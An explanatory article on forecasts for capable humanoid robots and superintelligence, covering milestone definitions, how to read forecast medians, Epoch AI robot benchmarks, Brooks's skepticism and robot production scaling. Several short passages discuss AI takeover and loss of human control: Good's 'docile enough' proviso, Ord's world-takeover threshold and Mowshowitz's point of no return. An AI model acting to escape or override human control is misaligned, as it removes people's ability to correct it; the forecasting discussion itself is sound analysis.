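# When humanlike robots and superintelligence might arrive, and how much room for error there would be

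## What counts as an android and what counts as superintelligence

An android is a robot that resembles a human being. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most forecasts are about when ASI, or an android able to do most of the manual work people do, might arrive. Neither exists yet. The margin for error is how large a mistake humanity could make, or how long a mistake could go uncorrected, before the damage became permanent.

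Forecasts for both androids and superintelligence shift with the definitions, sometimes by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, finds this 69-year gap puzzling, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the respondents pictured people keeping a few jobs that a machine could technically do, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they did not think hard about the question.

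### Robots that look human and robots that can work

The word "android" originally described how a machine looked. Ephraim Chambers used "androides" in his *Cyclopaedia* of 1728 for an automaton that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus had supposedly made. Actroid, a modern example developed by Osaka University, debuted at a robot exhibition in Tokyo in 2003. It looks like a young woman, and it blinks, speaks and seems to breathe, but these features wouldn't help it do practical work such as cleaning a kitchen.

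A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a torso, head, two arms and two legs, though its face may be a blank plate. Engineers usually choose this shape because stairs, door handles and tools already fit human bodies. But the shape is a poor guide to ability, since a humanoid that walks well may still fail to open an unfamiliar jar.

A general-purpose robot, by contrast, can do most manual tasks a person can, including in places it has never been in. It can have any shape, such as a wheeled base with three arms. The hard part is transfer, the roboticists' term for handling objects, places and tasks that were not part of the robot's training. Loading a dishwasher in a stranger's house is much harder than loading the one in the laboratory where engineers trained the robot. Most robot forecasts are about this kind of ability, because the economic effects come from the work a robot does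 rather than from how human it looks. For forecasting purposes, an android is a humanoid robot that can do general work.

People also disagree about whether AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, must include physical work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a much-cited AGI question has four conditions, one of which involves robotic manipulation. 80,000 Hours considers that definition both too strict and too loose. Software could do most remote jobs and still not qualify, because robotics lags. Yet a system could qualify without being able to carry through a long project or produce a new scientific insight. Two forecasters who agreed about every future event could therefore give different dates for AGI if only one of them required physical skills.

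### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to a ladder of milestones

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

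That proviso raises the question of how much room for error there would be. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good also thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which few forecasters would now say. The period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence is now called takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, it sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power becomes available.

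Good's definition is also of limited use for tracking progress, because it describes only the endpoint and none of the steps toward it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI and defines narrower milestones. The wording for the Automated Coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the wording for the Superhuman AI Researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The examples are illustrations.

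| Milestone | Test | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The engineers leave, and AI still writes and repairs the code for the next model on schedule |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | A training run fails, and AI picks the experiment that finds the cause as shrewdly as the best person in the field |
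| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or betters the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system audits a company, drafts a merger contract and plans a clinical trial, each as well as a leading specialist |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The system outclasses the best tax lawyer alive by twice the margin by which that lawyer outclasses an ordinary one |

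A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder in its "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company still needs people to decide what is worth trying until it has a Superhuman AI Researcher.

The AI Futures Project gives more exact tests for the upper two milestones. A TED-AI, if it appeared today with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once. An ASI must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

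The group works this out most fully for AI researchers, measuring ability in standard deviations (a unit of spread) above the median:

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)]

If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion would reach that level, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The formula is precise, but nobody could find a human of that ability to compare the AI with, so observers would have to infer its ability from its work.

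No milestone in the table involves a body, so a TED-AI could run a construction firm's accounts, planning and legal department without being able to lay a brick.

A precise test makes bets easy to settle, but a vaguer one may be closer to what people need to plan for. The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside: hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside it, even if they can't say at which step they entered. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, instead forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether such a threshold had passed. Ord granted that the definition was vague, but replied that a precise test, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, makes forecasters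 guess how hard the last 1% will be. People might insist on a human in those jobs for legal or personal reasons, which have little to do with how dangerous or useful the AI is.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a spread of chances over many years, which people then squeeze into one number. The usual choice is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. For a group, it is the date from the middle member. Suppose a forecaster gives these invented chances for the first robot that can clean any ordinary kitchen:

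| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 14% |
| 2029 | 11% | 25% |
| 2030 | 9% | 34% |
| 2031 | 7% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 14% | 65% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% | 75% |
| After 2060 | 5% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | – |

The running total passes 50% in 2033, so 2033 is the median, but a headline saying that an expert predicts kitchen robots in 2033 would leave out most of the forecast. The forecaster gives 2033 itself only a 5% chance, and the three years from 2032 to 2034 together about 12%. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2028, yet the forecaster is 86% sure that the robot will not have arrived by the end of that year.

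Quartiles restore some of what a median leaves out. The lower quartile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance, and the upper quartile is the date by which they see a 75% chance. In this example, they are the end of 2029 and the end of 2060, so the median is about four years after the lower quartile and 27 years before the upper. Real forecasts are often just as lopsided, because progress can come only so much sooner than expected but can be delayed indefinitely. In Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, the 10% date is about two and a half years before the median, and the 90% date is about forty years after it. Ord observes that most people who hear a named year take it as the point when they may start complaining that the event has not happened.

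*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was the forecasters' most likely year; their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared its median with the earlier most likely year and reported the difference as a delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that these were different quantities. The forecasters had moved their dates later at that time, but the comparison exaggerated the change.

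A date can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. Some forecasters give dates that assume the event will eventually happen. Under that assumption, the beliefs behind the kitchen forecast give earlier dates. Removing the 20% for "never" means dividing each running total by 0.8, which raises the total for 2031 to 51%. The median moves two years earlier, and the upper quartile falls from 2060 to about 2038.

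Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows development. For some time, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts assumed this. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, while some of them were assuming there would be none. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, and its November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

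The difference can be large. Suppose the kitchen forecast assumes no slowdown, but the forecaster sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would push every date back five years. The chance of a robot by the end of 2033 then falls from 51% to 0.6 × 51% + 0.4 × 14%, or about 36%, and the median moves to 2036. A date that assumes no slowdown is not evidence that a slowdown would fail or won't happen, because the forecaster deliberately left that question out.

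### Four events that people call "arrival"

"Kitchen robots by 2033" could refer to a first demonstration, products on sale or wide use. Even a careful forecast can mislead readers who have the wrong one in mind. A first demonstration could be a company's film of its robot cleaning a kitchen, perhaps after many attempts. The robot is on sale once households can order one at a known price and get help when it breaks. Wide use means that robots do a sizeable share of the cleaning in ordinary homes, which takes factories as well as a good design. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says a common error is to forecast what AI "could" do instead of what it "will" do.

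Software spreads faster than machinery, but the gaps remain. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It might lack the relationships, trust and knowledge of a particular workplace that senior roles require, and Ord guesses that acquiring them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A company could also use an AI researcher in-house and never sell it, so outsiders would see no product launch.

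The remaining event is the loss of human control. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a point after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome, and distinguishes it from the moment AI takes over AI research and from any visible takeover. Mowshowitz expects people to lose control gradually rather than at a single moment, but still finds it useful to talk about such a point.

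Forecasters have confused the point of no return with other milestones. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, gave roughly even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts lists that statement as a median date for AGI. But AGI and the point of no return could be years apart. People might still be able to switch off an AI as good as top experts long after it was built, or they might come to depend so heavily on weaker systems that they could not withdraw them. The margin for error depends on the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return, which could come well before most people have used the technology.

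## When robots might do most manual work

Robots already do some manual work for paying customers, mostly in places arranged to suit the robots. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks, drawing on demonstrations, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists. The assessment covered robots of any shape that worked without human control. It excluded most industrial robots now in use, which repeat scripted movements or follow a remote operator.

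### What robots could do in early 2026

The assessment has five stages, from early research to production deployment.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
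| Validated in the lab | Most of the necessary skills, fairly reliably, in a controlled setting | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work that is safe, good enough and worth its cost | Picking items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

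Carrying a person, delivering food and inspecting things underwater mainly involve moving from one place to another, and robots were already doing all three outside the laboratory. The other 11 tasks mainly involve handling objects, and warehouse picking was the only one of them that robots were doing outside the laboratory. One reason is that moving around requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but an error that large would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

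Epoch AI also collected success rates and speeds, many of which came from the companies that built the robots.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Transfer to new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human speed or faster | Thousands of kinds of object, in a fixed setting |
| Sorting packages | About 95% over one hour | Four times slower than a person | Not shown |
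| Inserting cables | 100% for four rigid connectors; 99% for flexible cables on battery packs | 27 seconds per rigid connector; human speed on the battery packs | Not shown inside a PC case |
| Folding laundry | 99.4% for napkins, 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for jeans | 60% of human speed for napkins; at least ten times slower than a person for jeans | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Cleaning a kitchen | No robot has done the whole task | Loading a dishwasher: about 40% slower than a person | Some wiping and storing in new homes |
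| Cooking | Unclear | 60% of human speed at the stove; a sandwich took 2.5 times as long | No robot has learned a new recipe from a few examples |
| Assembling furniture | No robot has done the whole task | Not measured | Not shown |

The warehouse figures come from machines with narrow roles. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in an area closed to people, can handle a book or a bag of Skittles, and it signals for help when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first.

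The weaker results came from easier tasks than the tests require. In the cable test, a robot must connect three cables inside a computer case, and the computer must then start. No robot had tried this, and the rates in the table come from connectors that were easy to reach. In the nearest attempt at assembling furniture, a robot at Berkeley held planks of a single type in position while a person drove the screws, and the last plank had special handles. In the cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

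Small failure rates add up over repeated tasks. A robot that folds each shirt correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through a basket of 20 without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent. At the napkin rate of 99.4%, the chance is 89%. A badly folded shirt does little harm, though, and Epoch AI thinks a robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. A household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover that price in a little over two years.

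Epoch AI considers speed a lesser obstacle. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. That is only 2.5 times as long as a person's eight-hour shift, so the extra hours only partly make up for the slower pace. Speed matters less at home, where few people would mind if the laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations feature a robot that engineers trained for that task in that setting, and Epoch AI warns against assuming it could do the same elsewhere. Homes change more often than warehouses, which can keep the same shelves and bins for years. Some of the best evidence of transfer in homes came from the startup Physical Intelligence, which trained a model on data from around 104 homes. A robot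 using the model then tidied bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it often failed at the first attempt.

### What the rest of 2026 added

Since then, companies have tried to move robots into ordinary homes. In June, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that a company in Wuhan would lend 100 humanoids to households free of charge from the third quarter. A day earlier, Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that a first batch of 100 had already entered household testing. Both articles appear to describe the same robots, called SeeLight S1. One of them served a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes, which is more than Epoch AI had seen robots do with microwaves, but it did so in a model flat of about 150 square metres. If the robots can work unaided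 in 100 occupied homes, tidying will have moved from "validated in the lab" to a pilot deployment.

In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a San Francisco company betting on humanoids to provide a home-cleaning service. Paying customers would be a better sign of progress than a film, but only if the robot does the work itself, and remote operators are common in this industry. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks says every robot food delivery involves at least three people: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He complains that the "homes" in humanoid films are movie sets with wide walkways and nobody around.

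Physical Intelligence announced in October, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that other companies could now adapt its models to their own machines. One early partner, Actor, has an autonomous wheel loader that scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck on a commercial site in Utah, with no operator on board. Most early users ran their robots through Physical Intelligence's cloud service, and some had trouble with network connections. A robot that depends on a distant computer may therefore be a poor choice for carrying a frail person downstairs, even if it is fine on a production line.

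There is also new evidence that skills can transfer from one robot body to another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes how the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. Engineers had trained it to do other jobs with those arms, but to fold only with much smaller, hobby-grade ones. If this works widely, a demonstration recorded on one robot could help to train many others.

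### How a robot foundation model learns

Most of the harder results above come from robot foundation models. A foundation model is a large neural network that engineers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Most current robot models follow the design of RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains how Google built it:

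1. Google began with PaLM-E, a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that could already interpret text and images.
2. Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, workers steered the robots by remote control through more than 130,000 short jobs, such as opening a drawer and putting something in it.
3. Engineers trained PaLM-E on the recordings until it could respond to a camera image and an instruction with numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Here 128, 91 and 241 give a position for the robot's gripper, the next three numbers give its angle, and 217 sets how far it opens.
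4. To carry out an instruction, the robot moves a few inches as the numbers direct and sends back a fresh picture, and the model produces new numbers. One task can take dozens of rounds.

Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. Its advantage is that it can combine what it learned from the internet with what it learned from robots. Google's researchers told RT-2 to move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and it did, although she wasn't in any of the robot recordings.

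Other companies start from different data. The robot maker 1X uses models that generate video and derives the robot's actions from the video, while Skild AI trains its models in simulations of many robot bodies. All of them are betting that broad training works better than training afresh for each task. Epoch AI cites a supporting test by the Toyota Research Institute. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, an adapted general model matched or beat models trained for single tasks on nearly all the tasks.

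A general model still needs fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the job it has to do. Physical Intelligence found that its partners went through much the same cycle for every job. People record demonstrations, engineers train the model on them, and the robot tries the task. Its failures, such as an ingredient that keeps falling out of a scoop, show what to record next. Even when this goes quickly, it can take days to teach one robot one job. Almond, a maker of two-armed robots, repeated the cycle for four days to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of small parts used in its own assembly.

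### Why robots lack the data they need

According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of the tasks in one set of difficult challenges. That is little data for a factory robot that will repeat one job for years. At nine hours per job, a home robot that had to do 200 different jobs would need 1,800 hours of data, or most of a working year. If the robot couldn't apply what it had learned to new settings and appliances, someone would have to collect some of that data again whenever the household moved or bought a new washing machine.

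More data doesn't always make up for a harder task. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Language models had an easier start. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from text that people had written for other purposes. Almost nobody produces robot data in everyday life. If Google's 130,000 recordings lasted half a minute each, they would total about 1,100 hours. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) concludes that how fast robotics advances will depend on good training data and on how well developers combine it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

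One way around the shortage is to film people instead of steering robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. That is about 900 times the estimate for Google's collection, and the company equates it to about 170 years of waking life. The company also reports a scaling law, meaning that performance improves in a regular way with more human video. These claims come from a press release by a company that sells robots, but if other laboratories can reproduce the results, the shortage of robot data will matter much less. The models are growing too. Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, reports on one with about four times as many parameters as PaLM-E.

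### Brooks's case that video leaves out touch

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more video would not be enough, because dexterity depends on things a camera can't record. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, when his group at MIT began work on one called Cog. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, so he also has a stake in the argument.

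Brooks's essay, from September 2025, starts with machine learning's great successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that engineers first put the data into a form that suited human senses or human language, although people often say these systems learned everything from raw data. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems use a network that recognises an object wherever it is in the picture, an idea that came from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into tokens. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and playing back touch.

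People rely on touch constantly. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

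Robots usually learn without any of this information. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, says that teaching robots by remote control leaves out force at the wrists, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch. He also guesses that the robots are precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits matter little for towels and T-shirts, because a robot can pinch a corner, lift it and see whether it has a good grip. Brooks and Holson would therefore expect the high success rates for laundry. Buttoning a shirt does require finger control, and the shirts in Physical Intelligence's demonstrations had to be buttoned before the robot started.

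Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of rule. Their models generally go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Researchers would have to work out how to teach that too, then spend years making it reliable in the laboratory and years more turning it into a product. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts this view with that of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who imagines humanoids as all-purpose assistants, an idea Brooks calls "pure fantasy thinking".

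The experiment with numbed fingers only partly supports this conclusion. The woman did light the match, in about 28 seconds, and a household robot that was four times slower than a person would still be useful. Lacking a sense of touch might slow a robot down without making the task impossible. But unlike a robot that learns from video, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had spent a lifetime learning to handle small things with all her senses.

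### How the builders reply

The best reply so far comes from Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics", a set of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks cited it as a list of things that humanoids could not do. By February 2026, Epoch AI reports, Physical Intelligence's robots had managed some of them, including opening a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". So robots could already do more without touch than the essay might lead a reader to expect. But across the company's Olympic tasks the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. Opening the door with a key took five times as long as it would take a person, and nobody showed the robot opening a different lock.

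The Chinese battery maker CATL may be another counterexample. Its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs while the attached cables twist and sag, and CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed. If the robots also save money, CATL is already profiting from humanoids with a little dexterity, about a decade earlier than Brooks expected. But this is one movement in one factory, and Brooks has never doubted that engineers can get a robot to repeat a single task.

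The broader reply is that each new job will be easier to teach than the last. Physical Intelligence argues that the difficulties would be insurmountable if companies had to solve the whole problem from scratch for every application, but that a shared model gives each company a head start. Its developers also learn from how customers' robots fail. According to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), speakers at Davos that year agreed that the core technical groundwork was largely complete, though home robots would need further advances.

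Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take an entire company. If so, a general model would not immediately produce a general-purpose robot. Robots would spread through manual work one trade at a time, as fast as companies could gather data and find customers.

Brooks expects a long wait even after the research succeeds. In Brooks's experience, a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software often takes another 20 years to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway. In 2026 Waymo, the American market leader, had a licence to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's traffic. These time scales come from research that people did, so they might shrink if AI did much of the work.

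### Published dates for capable robots

Forecasting sites give some of the most explicit dates. The best-known question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. Forecasters put the chance at 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers humanoids for domestic tasks. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* includes a newer group of questions, the Epoch AI robotics series, by the forecaster Yann Rivière, who also writes about robots for Epoch AI.

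Banks and company leaders usually have more at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects humanoids to spend years in warehouses and factories before they reach homes. Buntz (2025), in *The $15 billion bet*, quotes a prediction that many homes will have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030".

| Date or chance | When made | What would have to happen | Who made the forecast, and their stake |
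|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | By September 2025 | Humanoids take over most human jobs | Venture capitalists whom Brooks met; they profit if robot companies do well |
| 2027 | March 2026 | Humanoids unload trucks | Bank of America, in Fortune; it has investors as clients |
| 74% by the end of 2029 | July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns from video goes on sale for under $20,000 | 112 forecasters on Metaculus; their reputations depend on accuracy |
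| Not until 2030 | October 2025 | Many homes have a humanoid | A prediction quoted by Buntz |
| 3.47 million by the end of 2030 | October 2025 | Companies sell this many humanoids for domestic tasks | 23 forecasters on Metaculus |
| August 2032 | December 2026 | General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | 16 forecasters on Metaculus |
| Not before 2035 | January 2018 | An affordable robot can get around almost any American home | Brooks; makes wheeled robots |
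| 2030 to 2040 | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Brooks |
| After 2036 | March 2025 | Robot hands in real use stop being "pathetic" next to human ones | Brooks |
| 2040s | March 2026 | Humanoids become household products | Bank of America, in Fortune |

Several of Brooks's dates are the earliest he thinks something could happen, not his median estimates. He predicted an affordable robot "not before 2035", so he could still be right if it arrived much later. He also expected an expensive version no earlier than 2030, but in mid-2026 he doubted both dates because no laboratory had yet demonstrated the ability. Brooks grades his own predictions, so his results call for some caution. He finds that he has been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist.

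Company leaders' predictions have tended to be further off. Brooks's 2018 dates for landing people on Mars were far later than those of Musk, who also runs SpaceX, and Brooks now considers even his own dates wildly optimistic. In 2019 a large American carmaker and a maker of humanoid robots released a film of a robot stepping out of a van and carrying a package to a doorstep. Seven years later, Brooks had not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot making such deliveries. Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue, which gives investors a reason to buy shares whether or not the robot can do tasks that require dexterity.

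### How much of the spread comes from wording

Bank of America's forecast for humanoid robots depends heavily on the setting, ranging from 2027 for unloading trucks to the 2040s for household use, a gap of at least 13 years. Timing also depends on whether the robot has to be humanoid. Stretch, which is not, already unloads containers in commercial warehouses.

Current prices explain some of the optimism about the $20,000 robot. A Unitree G1 humanoid already costs $13,500 and 1X's Neo costs $20,000, while Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000. The cheaper robots don't have the best record at household tasks. It remains uncertain whether the judges will accept one of them as "general-purpose" and able to learn from video, and the question's title sets no success rate. The forecasters list uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that raise the probability, so some of the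 74% may reflect an expectation that the judges will be lenient.

The same question could resolve as "yes" without contradicting Brooks. A $15,000 robot could learn from a video to put toys in a box and still get stuck on the stairs of an ordinary house. The sales forecast is also compatible with Bank of America's later date. The world has roughly two billion households, so 3.47 million domestic humanoids would reach fewer than two in every thousand, which is not yet wide use.

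Forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question, such as Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which is about how employment in those jobs will change by 2035. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster, considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, costly and power-hungry, with immature perception and dexterity. Another expects real effects in the near term. Rivière notes that replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots, however capable they were. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly factories could build them.

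The forecasts conflict most over construction. Sixteen forecasters expect robots to be able to build a small house by August 2032, while Brooks expects robot hands to remain pathetic beyond 2036. Building a house normally involves tools, screws and cables, which Epoch AI found robots handled worst in February 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if builders change the work to suit clumsy hands, perhaps by using prefabricated parts that are easy to grip. Something similar has happened in warehouses, where robots with suction cups had trouble with some packages, and over the years the cups and retailers' soft packaging have changed to suit each other. How soon robots do most manual work therefore depends partly on how much of it people are willing to redesign.

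## How long it would take to build robots in large numbers

Each new robot takes metal, motors, factory space and time to build, whereas software can be copied to a million computers overnight. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot calls building a prototype, setting up supply chains and maintaining robots for years "entirely separate challenges".

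Today's robots can't do most manual work. In an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if that suddenly changed.

### A fast trend from a tiny base

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Other kinds of robot were more numerous, but their numbers were growing more slowly.

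| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would grow from 16,000 a year to about 66 million in 2031, approaching the roughly 90 million cars and trucks the world makes annually. Denain and Rivière's extrapolation gives about 75 million, which they consider very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, and demand for those uses is limited.

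The trend is still some evidence, because manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese companies sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' price.

The humanoid boom has continued so far. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, close to four times as many as a year earlier, as expected from a six-month doubling time. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, with over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter alone.

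Nobody knows the true number, though. For the same half-year, another research firm counted 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the group did not disclose how it counted. Even one company's total depends on what is counted. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

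Factory capacity is not the main limit for now. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ended the year able to make more than 6,000 annually. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that humanoids must next show they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production on this scale.

### What happened in wartime

If robots became good enough to replace many workers, demand for them would jump and money would hardly limit production. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which demand for a complex product suddenly rose, and compared how much annual output multiplied before and after each shock.

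| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times |

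In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For quadruped robots, for example, doubling every ten months means multiplying output by about 2.3 each year. A shock of that size would raise that multiplier to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months.

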